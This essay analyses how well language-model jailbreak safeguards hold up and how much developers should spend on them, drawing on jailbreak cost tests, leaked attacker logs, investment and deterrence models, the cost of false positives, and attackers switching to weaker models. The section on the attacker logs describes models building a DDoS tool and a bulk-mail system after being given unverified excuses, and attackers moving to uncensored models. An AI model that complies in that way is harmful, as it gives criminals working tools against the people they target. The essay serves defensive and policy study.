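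Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker "will have to spend" this much. That claim is too strong, because the bound applies to average spending. If exactly 3 in 1,000 attempts worked, an attacker who spent a tenth as much would still have about a 9% chance of success.

The bound also applies only to this search method. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with no failures in the table. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so the criticism doesn't come from a rival.

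The automatic grader's errors may also have hidden some jailbreaks. It missed 23.6% of the attempts that human judges counted as successful, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, even a perfect biology attack would score only 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The true miss rate must vary between attacks, because the expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of any in biology is weaker evidence than it seems. Grader error probably doesn't explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI, because FAR.AI's staff read 200 responses from these companies' slightly older models and found no successful jailbreak.

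The most important omission from FAR.AI's test is adaptive attacks, which use the target's responses to improve the next attempt. The researchers left them out deliberately because each one needs its own search against the live model, and running a search for every attack and request would have been too expensive. An attacker who wants only one jailbreak doesn't have this problem. Adaptive attacks can also work where fixed ones stop making progress, so the test leaves out the attacks that matter most for the two strongest models tested. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

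The evasion cost also includes any loss of answer quality, which was large for the disguises tested on Claude Opus 4. FAR.AI didn't measure the accuracy of the answers. Timm and colleagues cite newer research suggesting that the loss of quality disappears as models become more capable, and AISI's best jailbreaks get answers almost as accurate as those of an unprotected model. A developer therefore can't count on lost quality to deter a skilled attacker.

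### Who attacks, and how hard do they try?

All of these tests use hired or volunteer attackers. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of logs from real attackers. AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save logs of users' requests on their computers, and some attackers had accidentally exposed their logs online.

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these attackers had all levels of skill and mostly used closed models, which run on the developer's servers behind its safeguards. The safeguards rarely stopped them, and most attackers got the model to comply with little effort. Cisco Talos found no sophisticated evasion techniques. When one attacker's model refused, the attacker switched to an uncensored model.

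These attackers were limited mostly by their own skill, and skilled attackers got much more out of the same models. One attacker, who seemed to know little about programming and to control almost 2,000 hijacked Android TVs, asked a model for software to overload other people's servers. The model supplied a basic version before it began to object, and the attacker then had to argue with it over every fix. The safeguard came too late to prevent the tool from being built, but it made the tool harder to maintain.

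In another case, an email defence from the 2000s hindered a bulk-mail operator after an AI safeguard had failed to. The operator used AI to build a system for sending messages to tens of millions of addresses, to find out which were still in use. The model's first response described the plan as close to phishing, but after the operator gave an unverified explanation, the model built most of the system. The operator never got DKIM, a standard check on a sender's identity, to work, and Gmail began to limit the mail.

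Logs that people expose by accident probably come from careless attackers, who may also be less skilled than average. Cisco sells security products, so it has some interest in the threat looking serious. More importantly, the logs are about cybercrime, so they are good evidence that ordinary criminals can get help with hacking and fraud, but little evidence about the much stricter filters for biological weapons. Other kinds of attacker are interested in those weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks.

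A 40-fold rise in the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak would not affect most of these criminals, because they weren't using expert methods. Applying developers' best filters to cybercrime as strictly as to biology would affect them, but it would also affect legitimate security researchers who make similar requests.

### Does the comparison with spam hold?

With both spam and jailbreaks, simple tricks stopped working against the best filters, a few companies pulled ahead of the rest, and old tricks kept working against weaker filters. But three differences affect what we can predict about jailbreaks from the history of spam.

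**Jailbreak attackers get feedback faster than spammers.** A spammer can send test messages to a Hotmail account, but this shows only whether one provider's filter lets them through. To find out whether the messages sell anything, the spammer has to run a real campaign. Someone attempting a jailbreak sees the model's full answer within seconds and can tell from it how close a failed attempt came. This makes it easier to improve an attack step by step.

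However, the developer also sees every attempt and can connect it to an account. OpenAI moves accounts with repeated suspicious requests to stricter settings, and suspends or bans some of them. The testers of Anthropic's 2026 filters needed about 198,000 attempts to find one serious weakness. If a developer closed each account after 50 blocked requests, an outsider would need almost 4,000 accounts to make that many attempts. Fast feedback is also less useful to people without expertise, who can't tell whether an answer is correct.

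**One successful jailbreak can do much more harm than one delivered spam message.** A filter that stops 99.9% of spam is excellent because the messages it misses usually do little damage. But if a filter stops 99.9% of attempts to get instructions for a weapon, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the successful attempt is a universal jailbreak, the attacker can also share it with others.

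A harmful answer does not necessarily lead to an attack. AISI notes that its tests don't measure whether the information is accurate or whether a beginner could use it.

**The best defences seem to generalise better.** Wu and colleagues' pessimistic formula assumes that each combination of techniques needs its own fix, and that an attacker with enough combinations to choose from nearly always succeeds. FAR.AI's results are hard to reconcile with the need for separate fixes. Its random test implies that at least 99.7% of the 100 million combinations fail against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither company can have fixed that many one at a time. Their safeguards must recognise something the combinations share, such as a harmful answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

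This doesn't rule out Wu and colleagues' conclusion, because their attacker looks for the weakest combination. Even if only 0.1% of the combinations worked, that would be 100,000 combinations.

Safeguards also seem to protect only against the kinds of attack the developer knows about. When OpenAI tested Astra's cyber safeguards against old jailbreaks and systematic variations of established attacks, none produced a working exploit on its benchmark. The new jailbreaks came from searches for new methods. A fix in one subject also doesn't necessarily help in another. Grok 4.5 resisted all ten universal biology jailbreaks that the expert had found for Grok 4.3, but in the other four areas the expert found about as many as before, or more.

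Spam filters had similar limits, since Hotmail's fix for spam written in numeric codes didn't help it catch spam that used pictures. But AI developers can check both the request and the model's answer, while an email provider can check only the message.

Adding more filters helps up to a point. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that nearly every jailbreak technique they tested was detected by at least one filter, and they suggest that earlier studies exaggerated the danger by testing models without filters. But a developer that ran all the filters and blocked whatever any of them flagged would also get all of their false positives. Xin and colleagues conclude that developers still need to strike a better balance between missed jailbreaks and false positives.

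### Would attackers save their best jailbreaks?

Researchers and developers may not be seeing the strongest jailbreaks, because attackers may be saving them for next year's more capable AI models. Spammers have little reason to save a good trick, since reaching an inbox next year will be worth about as much as reaching one now.

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, models this choice. The attacker has found a jailbreak that nobody else knows about and decides to wait Δ months before using it. Waiting has two effects:

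- The jailbreak may stop working, because the developer improves its filters or someone else reports the same weakness. The chance that it still works halves every *h* months, so after Δ months it is 2^(−Δ/*h*).
- The model becomes more capable. Capability doubles every τ months, and the essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to the value of a working jailbreak. If the jailbreak is worth 1 today, it is worth 1 + Δ/τ after Δ months.

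The expected value of waiting is the product of the two:

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/τ).

The attacker should wait as long as the value grows proportionally faster than the chance of survival shrinks. The chance of survival shrinks at a constant rate of (ln 2)/*h* per month. The value grows at a rate of 1/(τ + Δ), which falls as time passes because each month adds the same amount to a larger total. The two rates are equal when τ + Δ = *h*/ln 2, so the best delay is

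Δ* = *h*/ln 2 − τ,

or no delay if this is negative.

The essay takes τ = 4.3 months from estimates by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. With a half-life of six months, the best delay is 6/0.693 − 4.3, or about 4.4 months. The table shows the results for other half-lives.

| Half-life | Best delay | Chance the jailbreak still works | Expected value (using it now = 1) |
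|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.90 |
| 24 months | 30.3 months | 42% | 3.35 |

Attackers should therefore hold back only jailbreaks they expect to last. With a half-life of six months, waiting adds 22% to the expected value but brings a 40% chance of ending up with nothing, so a cautious attacker might well decide against it. If the half-life is below about three months, nobody should wait. Faster progress in capability makes waiting more attractive. If capability doubled twice as fast, the best delay for a six-month half-life would be 6.5 months.

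Nobody has measured the half-life of secret jailbreaks, but the essay cites an estimate that secret software flaws typically survive for about five years. At that half-life, the formula gives a delay of almost seven years, which is too long to be practical for a chatbot.

OpenAI's figures suggest that jailbreaks the developer knows about stop working much sooner. On its cybersecurity tests, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, which came out about two months later. If the success rate kept falling at that pace, it would halve in less than a month. Secret jailbreaks should last longer, since the developer can't train against them directly. But some will still fail against a new model's training and filters, even if the developer hasn't discovered them.

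The result also depends heavily on how the jailbreak's value grows. If its value doubled every time capability did, an attacker with *h* = 6 and τ = 4.3 would always gain by waiting another month, and so would never use it. If today's models can already do everything the attacker needs, the attacker has no reason to wait. The essay acknowledges that its assumption of steady growth could be wrong in either direction.

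Attackers may also be impatient, perhaps because they need money now or expect the police or a competitor to get in their way. Suppose an attacker values a gain half as much if it comes a year later. This has the same effect as shortening the half-life from six months to four, and it reduces the best delay from 4.4 months to about 1.5.

The formula also makes the less obvious assumption that the attacker can use the jailbreak only once, but real attackers can use one quietly for months. Unless use makes discovery more likely, they lose nothing by starting today and continuing with the next model. The essay argues that use does make discovery more likely, which is plausible for a large campaign, but the formula leaves out sparing use. That seems the best option for a patient attacker, and to the developer it would look much the same as holding the jailbreak back.

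The attackers in Talos's logs showed no sign of such planning, and didn't need to, because simple methods worked. The essay focuses more on well-funded groups, and describes it as "reasonably likely" that some of them are stockpiling jailbreaks, as groups already do with software flaws. There is no direct evidence of this yet, though a secret stockpile would leave little evidence.

The essay's other explanation needs fewer assumptions. Many people have the skills to build strong jailbreaks but no reason to bother, because current models can't do much for them. As models improve, some of these people will find the effort worthwhile. In Majumdar and Chavan's terms, the reward rises until θ exceeds the developer's *m*μ, and attackers who had stayed out start to search. Attacks would then become stronger even if nobody had saved jailbreaks for later use.

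Some jailbreaks are missing from the public record because researchers who report them through OpenAI's or Anthropic's reward programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks have to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these agreements hide the extent of the problem and may prevent a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other companies, and publish it once they and Anthropic have agreed on the timing.

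## How much should one developer spend on safeguards?

Safeguards that make a model slower to jailbreak also cost money, use computing power, and drive away some customers. At some point another round of testing or a stricter filter is no longer worthwhile. Economists studied the same decision for ordinary computer security in the early 2000s and concluded that a company should spend much less than it stands to lose, but that conclusion changes once the attacker can respond.

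### Spending against a fixed risk

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a company that wants to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Its expected loss is the chance of a breach times the damage. Spending more on security lowers that chance, but each dollar lowers it less than the one before. The company should stop when one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar.

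Gordon and Loeb work this out for two families of formulas. In one of them, each dollar removes the same share *k* of the remaining risk, so spending *z* dollars leaves an expected loss of E × e^(−*kz*). The next dollar then prevents a loss of *k*E × e^(−*kz*). Setting this equal to 1 gives the best amount to spend:

*z* = ln(*k*E)/*k*.

As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*k*E)/(*k*E). The share is largest, at 1/e or about 37%, when *k*E equals e (about 2.718). The same limit applies to the other family, in which each dollar removes a shrinking share of the remaining risk. In an example from that family, a breach is certain without extra spending and would cost $400,000. The company should spend $100,000, which halves the chance of a breach. Another $100,000 would prevent only about $67,000 of expected loss, because it would reduce the chance from a half to a third.

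Spending money on moderately vulnerable information may be better than spending it on the most vulnerable. In the first family, *k* is small when a breach is almost certain. If a breach would again cost $400,000, spending is worthwhile only when the initial chance of a breach is between about 10% and 70%. By the same logic, an AI developer might gain more by strengthening safeguards that already work fairly well than by defending a subject on which nearly every attack succeeds.

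The 37% limit has exceptions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows that the best amount to spend can reach 50% of the expected loss under the original assumptions, and almost 100% without a minor technical condition. For example, suppose a company expects to lose $100, and each dollar it spends prevents $1.11 of that loss until $90 has removed all of it. The company should spend the whole $90. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) cites later proofs that the limit holds whenever each dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. The $90 example doesn't meet this condition, because the last dollar removes all the remaining risk.

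Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, because people will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe. The 37% limit therefore doesn't apply to spending on biological weapons filters. And they assume that the company's spending doesn't affect how likely anyone is to attack.

### An attacker who can give up

Ebel and Mitra drop the assumption of a fixed threat. Their defender first chooses how much to spend, which determines the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attacker sees this chance and decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs *c*, and the attacker gains *G* if at least one succeeds.

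When the chance of success per attempt is below about *c*/G, even the first attempt costs more than its expected gain, so a rational attacker makes none. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach this point the price of deterrence.

In one of their examples, an attempt costs the attacker 1. A successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the defender 10. If the defender spends nothing, an attempt has a 75% chance of success. The table shows what happens as the defender spends more.

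| Defender's spending | Success per attempt | Attempts | Attacker succeeds at least once | Defender's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | 9.28 |
| 1.74 | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | 8.61 |
| 4 | 15% | 3.0 | 38% | 7.85 |
| 6.88 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | 6.88 |

Gordon and Loeb's formula, which ignores the attacker's response, gives a spending level of 1.74. The attacker then makes almost twice as many attempts as before and still usually succeeds. The defender does best by spending enough to deter the attacker. This takes 92% of the 7.5 that Gordon and Loeb would count as the expected loss, far above their limit on spending.

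Ebel and Mitra prove that the defender's best choice is always to pay for full deterrence, spend some smaller amount, or spend nothing. A small change in circumstances can change which of these is best. In an example where a breach costs $100,000, the defender should spend about $90,000 on deterrence if an attempt initially has a 79% chance of success, but nothing if the chance is 80%. The total cost is nearly the same either way, so a mistake near this boundary wouldn't matter much to the defender, though it would matter a great deal to anyone else the attack harms.

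### Partial protection or full deterrence

Majumdar and Chavan ask the same question about the race to find a weakness. As before, *m* and μ are the developer's discovery and repair rates, and *v* is the attacker's gain per month of access. The attacker wins with probability 1 − √(*m*μ/θ), where θ = *vr*/*c*_A. The new quantities are L, the developer's loss per month of access, and κ, the cost of raising the discovery rate by one unit.

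Suppose that L = 8 and *v* = 4, and that the attacker's costs, the attacker's skill and both of the developer's initial rates are 1. If the repair rate stays at 1, the developer's expected loss is

8 × (1 − √*m*/2).

A small increase in *m* reduces this loss at a rate of 2/√*m*. The benefit of more discovery is therefore 2 per unit at the initial rate of 1, and it falls to 1 per unit at a rate of 4, where the attacker gives up. This gives three cases:

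- If κ is 2 or more, the developer should buy no extra discovery.
- If κ is between 1 and 2, the developer should raise *m* until 2/√*m* = κ, and some attacks will still succeed.
- If κ is 1 or less, the developer should pay for full deterrence.

At κ = 1.5, the best discovery rate is (2/1.5)² = 1.78, and one attempt in three succeeds. The next table compares this with other choices at the same price.

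| Discovery rate | Extra spending | Attacker wins | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1.78 | 1.17 | 33% | 2.67 | 3.83 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 13% | 1.07 | 4.07 |
| 4 | 4.50 | 0% | 0 | 4.50 |

In Majumdar and Chavan's game, the defender's best choice saves only 0.17 compared with doing nothing, and full deterrence costs more than the harm it prevents. Each further unit of discovery prevents less loss than the one before, and the benefit falls below the price of 1.5 per unit well before the attacker gives up. In Ebel and Mitra's example, each unit of spending prevents at least 1.3 units of loss until the attacker is deterred, so the defender has no reason to stop earlier.

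A more motivated attacker doesn't always justify a larger budget. The table shows the best response at κ = 1.5 when the attacker's gain, the developer's loss or both are twice as large.

| Attacker's gain *v* | Developer's loss L | Best discovery rate | Extra spending | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1.78 | 1.17 | 33% |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 65% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 4.50 | 0% |
| 8 | 16 | 3.56 | 3.83 | 33% |

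If the attacker's gain doubles and nothing else changes, the attacker searches harder, and each unit of discovery achieves less. Extra spending is then worthwhile only if κ is below 1.41, so at κ = 1.5 the developer should drop its planned spending and accept that about two attempts in three will succeed.

If the loss doubles too, the developer should spend more than three times as much, and one attempt in three still succeeds. As long as partial protection is the best choice, the attacker's chance of winning is 1 − L/(2κθ), which depends on the ratio of the loss to the attacker's gain. A more capable model probably raises both the loss and the gain. A developer could therefore increase its safeguard budget by the right amount with every new model without the success rate of attacks ever falling.

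Full deterrence is worth paying for when κ is at most L*c*_A/(2*vr*), so the case for it is strongest when attacks do much more harm than they earn. Spam costs society about 100 times what it earns spammers. With *c*_A and *r* set to 1, that ratio would justify deterrence at any κ up to 50, but only for someone who bore all of the harm.

### Discovery or repair?

A developer can also pay to repair weaknesses faster. In the example, the first small improvement in the repair rate reduces the expected loss three times as much as the same improvement in the discovery rate. Both improvements make attacking less attractive, but faster repair also shortens every attack that succeeds.

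The advantage depends on how often attackers win. If the developer wins the race with probability *s*, a unit of repair is worth

(*m*/μ) × (2 − *s*)/*s*

times as much as a unit of discovery. With equal rates, this is 3 when the developer wins half the time, but only 1.2 when it wins ten times out of eleven. A developer that loses often should therefore put more of its money into repair.

Suppose discovery costs 1.5 per unit and repair costs 2. The best plan is to raise the repair rate to 1.63 and the discovery rate only slightly, to 1.09. The expected time under attack then falls from 0.33 months to 0.20, and the developer's total cost falls from 3.83 to 3.03. The attacker's success rate doesn't reflect this improvement because it is still one third, the same as when the developer could buy only discovery.

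Repair is especially valuable when effort costs the attacker little. Majumdar and Chavan also try lower prices, 0.6 for discovery and 1.2 for repair, and cut the attacker's cost of effort to an eighth of its earlier value. The developer should then spend all its extra money on repair, and its total cost is 4.10, compared with 6.57 if it can buy only discovery. If AI tools make jailbreaks easier to search for, developers would have more reason to speed up repair for harms that build up over time, such as fraud. For weapons instructions, where repair comes too late, the developer still has to buy discovery.

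### When is it sound to wait for attacks?

Testing in advance is wasteful if the developer looks in the wrong places. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) model a defender who faces 25 possible attacks and isn't sure which are cheapest for the attacker. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest unblocked attack if it is profitable, and the defender can then block it.

The defender in this model protects an asset worth $1 million and loses $25,000 to each successful attack. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000, and each of the others to cost $1,000 more than the last. The table shows how the results change as the defender becomes less certain about these costs. The return shown is the return on security spending.

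| Uncertainty | Advance defences if the defender can't react | Advance defences if it can | Rounds with an attack if it can | Return if it can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| Moderate | 12 | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| High | 0 | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| Very high | 0 | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

With moderate uncertainty, a defender who can't react buys one extra defence to be safe, and its return is only 31.2%. A defender who can react buys fewer defences in advance and lets attackers reveal which others it needs. With high uncertainty, the defender who can't react gives up on defence because it doesn't know what to protect. The ability to react can therefore reduce advance spending when uncertainty is moderate and make it worthwhile when uncertainty is high.

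British banks faced this kind of uncertainty when they introduced chip cards with PINs. They correctly expected fraud in shops to fall, but fraud in online purchases rose much more than they had forecast.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) gives conditions under which reacting to attacks works about as well as planning ahead. The defender divides a fixed budget among the routes into a system, and money spent on a route makes it more expensive to attack. After every attack, the defender moves some of the budget, but not all of it, to the routes the attacker used. Over enough rounds, the attacker's return on the cost of attacking comes arbitrarily close to what it would be against the best fixed defence, even though that defence is planned with knowledge of every route from the start.

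This result requires that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can move its budget without penalty, and that the defender sees each attack. The budget condition is often realistic, because an AI developer can reassign testers and retrain filters fairly easily. The last condition is less likely to hold, because a successful jailbreak may look like ordinary use.

Waiting therefore seems reasonable for nuisances and small frauds that the developer can detect, but reckless for weapons of mass destruction. Even with fraud, waiting may harm other people while it saves the defender money. Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own costs and note that public policy may have to make up for the harm to everyone else.

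### The bill for false positives

None of these investment models accounts for the legitimate requests that a filter blocks. Harmful requests are rare, so even a filter with a low error rate can block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, then out of 10 million requests the filter blocks 950 harmful ones and almost 100,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

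If each false positive costs the user and the developer $2 in lost time and business, the filter pays for itself only if blocking a harmful request prevents at least $210 of harm on average. The table shows how this figure changes under other assumptions.

| Share of requests that are harmful | False positive rate | False positives per harmful request blocked | Harm that each block must prevent |
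|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 11 | $21 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 105 | $210 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,500 | $21,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 530 | $1,050 |

A filter against biological weapons can easily pass this test. If one blocked request in a million would have led to a $100 billion catastrophe, each block prevents $100,000 of expected harm. A filter against minor hacking may fail the test, since many attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

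A developer deciding whether to make a filter stricter should look only at the extra requests it would block. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra roughly illustrate why. Astra refused 16.7 percentage points more of the harmful requests than Sol, and 3.7 points more of the harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, Astra would block about 570 harmless requests for each harmful one overall, but about 2,200 additional harmless requests for each additional harmful one it caught compared with Sol. The two models differ in more than strictness, so this is only an illustration, but the last improvements in safety probably block many more harmless requests per harmful one caught than the average suggests.

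False positives can also change the best investment in Majumdar and Chavan's game. Suppose discovery costs 0.9 per unit, which is low enough to make deterrence worthwhile. If the fixes also block legitimate requests and this adds 0.3 per unit, the total cost is 1.2. The best discovery rate then falls from 4 to 2.78, and one attack in six succeeds.

Some users are angry that safeguards block legitimate work. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a post by a software developer on the blog ./techtipsy, describes one case. Claude Code found a security flaw in the blogger's own product, and then Anthropic's safeguard stopped the work. The blogger confirmed and fixed the flaw with GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights. The safeguard delayed a legitimate repair, while criminals, as the post points out, can use unrestricted models without asking anyone.

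Anthropic runs a verification programme for security professionals who need fewer restrictions. According to ./techtipsy, applicants have to wait several business days, show an identity document and give up any exemption from data retention, and Anthropic may still refuse them. This is one person's angry account, but it identifies real problems. A company with confidential code may be unable to accept the data terms, and someone dealing with a break-in can't wait several days.

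Such a programme can still be worthwhile. If the people who verify themselves would otherwise have had 60% of the false positives, the harm that each block must prevent falls from $210 to $84, so the developer can justify a stricter filter for everyone else. The reduction is smaller if many professionals don't apply, and attackers who get through verification face weaker safeguards.

### From testing hours to expected harm

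To compare these costs with the benefits, a developer needs to know how much harm its safeguards prevent. Testers usually report how long a jailbreak took to find, which doesn't measure harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written partly by researchers at AISI, shows how to use those times to estimate harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level.

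The developer first pays testers to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how many answers each tester gets over time. Banning testers would interrupt the test, so the developer lets them continue and adds the time they would have lost to a ban. A separate team estimates this time by trying to get new accounts despite identity checks.

Experts then estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they are willing to keep trying, and how likely they are to succeed after a given amount of time, with and without an unprotected AI model. Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. If someone with the unprotected model would need 50 days to reach a certain chance of success, and the safeguards add 30 days, that person now needs 80. The expected harm per year is

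number of attempts × average chance of success × damage per success.

A simplified example shows what testing hours are worth. Suppose 20 people without expertise try to build a weapon each year. Each needs 300 eight-hour working days without AI, or 50 with an unprotected model. Anyone who keeps working that long has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. People give up at a constant rate, after 60 working days on average. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, the safeguards cause no further delay.

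| Situation | Working days needed | Share who last that long | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 300 | 0.7% | $13 million |
| AI without safeguards | 50 | 43% | $869 million |
| Jailbreak takes 7 hours | 51 | 43% | $857 million |
| Jailbreak takes 70 hours | 59 | 38% | $751 million |
| Jailbreak takes 700 hours | 138 | 10% | $202 million |

In 2025, a government expert needed about seven hours to get past a well-defended model's biology safeguards. If the people in this example could do it as quickly, the safeguards would prevent almost none of the harm, because one day hardly matters to someone planning to spend months. If they needed 100 times as long, the same safeguards would prevent about three-quarters of the harm. The ratio between expert and novice times therefore matters as much as the expert's time, and it is much harder to measure.

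Clymer and colleagues handle this by requiring testers to be more skilled than the attackers, so that any errors are on the side of caution. But they warn that overly cautious estimates can raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. Treating every novice as an expert could be an example of this mistake.

The table also shows why the 37% limit may not apply to safeguards. Making the jailbreak take 70 hours instead of 7 prevents just over $100 million of harm a year, while going from 70 to 700 prevents about $550 million. If each tenfold increase costs the developer the same amount, the later spending removes a larger share of the remaining risk, and the limit can fail when that happens. A developer that judged its safeguards by the first improvement might stop spending too early.

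All of this protection can disappear if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, since nobody else then has to search for one. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to keep testing after release, and even to buy jailbreaks on black markets when the price is low enough for an amateur to pay. In their simulation of a sudden safeguard failure, expected harm takes three months to pass the acceptable level because people need time to carry out their plans, so a developer that responds within a month is fast enough. They acknowledge that this reasoning doesn't work for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

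### What a reported jailbreak can cost

A jailbreak can also cost a developer money even if nobody uses it to do harm. This happened to Anthropic in June 2026, when it suspended Claude Fable 5 three days after release because of the US government's reaction to Amazon's jailbreak. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the government worked with Anthropic on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts before the model returned.

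People disagreed about whether the safeguards had failed in any important way. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, read the government's report at Anthropic's request and says the company isn't paying her. According to *The Atlantic*, quoted in Willison (2026), she said the researchers were asking for help finding and fixing bugs, and called this "the model working as intended" for defence. She also argued, in an article Willison discusses, that the restrictions themselves harmed American cyber defence.

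Other researchers' claims led to a similar disagreement. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) wrote that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic responded to one researcher's public jailbreak claim by saying that the demonstration didn't bypass its safety classifiers at all.

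The suspension lasted 19 days, or about 5% of a year. A developer that thought there was a one-in-ten chance of a similar suspension each year, and could prevent it completely, should be willing to spend up to about 0.5% of the model's annual revenue on prevention. This estimate ignores customers who leave for good and the work of dealing with the government, so the true figure could be higher.

This risk doesn't fit the deterrence models well. A researcher who looks for jailbreaks in order to report them doesn't stop when attacks become unprofitable, and a government may react to a jailbreak that wouldn't earn a criminal any money. Faster repair helps only if the government is willing to wait for it. A developer that fears a suspension also has a reason to block harmless requests that could look bad in a report, which increases the losses from false positives.

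One developer's weak safeguards, or the belief that they are weak, can also delay a competitor's product. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar concerns.

### How much depends on the unknown inputs?

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models, and damage is especially uncertain. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a pilot survey of security experts and skilled forecasters. Their median estimate of annual damage from computer worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, when they considered a scenario in which AI made the ability to develop elite exploits widely available.

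An error much smaller than that can change the recommended budget completely. In the example with κ = 1.5, a loss of 8 justifies partial protection. If the true loss is 6, the developer should spend nothing extra, and if it is 12, the developer should pay for full deterrence. The next table shows the total cost of each policy when the true loss is a fifth of the estimate, equal to it, or five times as large.

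| Policy | True loss 1.6 | True loss 8 | True loss 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | 0.80 | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Partial protection | 1.70 | 3.83 | 14.50 |
| Full deterrence | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

Even when deterrence is the worst choice, it isn't the worst by much, while spending too little can be very expensive. A developer that is unsure about the loss therefore has a good reason to spend more than its best single estimate of that loss suggests.

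Uncertainty about the attacker, by contrast, weakens the case for spending on deterrence. If the attacker's gain is twice what the developer believes, a budget meant to deter the attacker fails, and 29% of attempts succeed. With a loss of 8, the total cost is 6.84, compared with 5.17 for no extra spending.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a successful attack causes 80 units of harm per month, of which the developer bears only 8. At κ = 1.5, the developer minimizes its own total cost by choosing partial protection, which leaves everyone else with an expected loss of 24. Full deterrence would remove that loss and raise the developer's total cost by only 0.67.

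## What changes when attackers can switch to another model?

In the last section's investment models, the attacker has only one target. In practice, people can switch to another model when one refuses their request, as one of the attackers in Cisco Talos's logs did. Safety researchers do this too. When Timm and colleagues built FAR.AI's jailbreak test, they wanted AI models to rate how harmful the test requests were, but closed models often refused, so they used open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Moving from a well-defended model to a less defended one is called displacement, and it changes how useful a safeguard is.

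### The lowest price on offer

If several models are equally useful for an attack, and getting past the safeguards of model *i* costs *c*ᵢ, a rational attacker picks the cheapest and pays min(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ). FAR.AI's average prices ran from $58 for Grok 4.5 to more than roughly $14,000 for the two strongest models. The table applies these prices to an attack worth $5,000.

| Improvement | Lowest price | Does the attack still pay? |
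|---|---|---|
| None | $58 | Yes |
| The two strongest models become ten times as expensive to jailbreak | $58 | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 catches up with the two strongest | $278 | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both catch up | About $14,000 | No |
| Both catch up, but an equally useful open-weight model has no working safeguards | $0 | Yes |

Attackers who can switch models will choose the one that is easiest to jailbreak, so hardening the strongest models doesn't prevent any attacks. Hardening the weakest model helps, but only until it is as hard to jailbreak as the next weakest, so one developer's work may achieve little until another developer also hardens its model.

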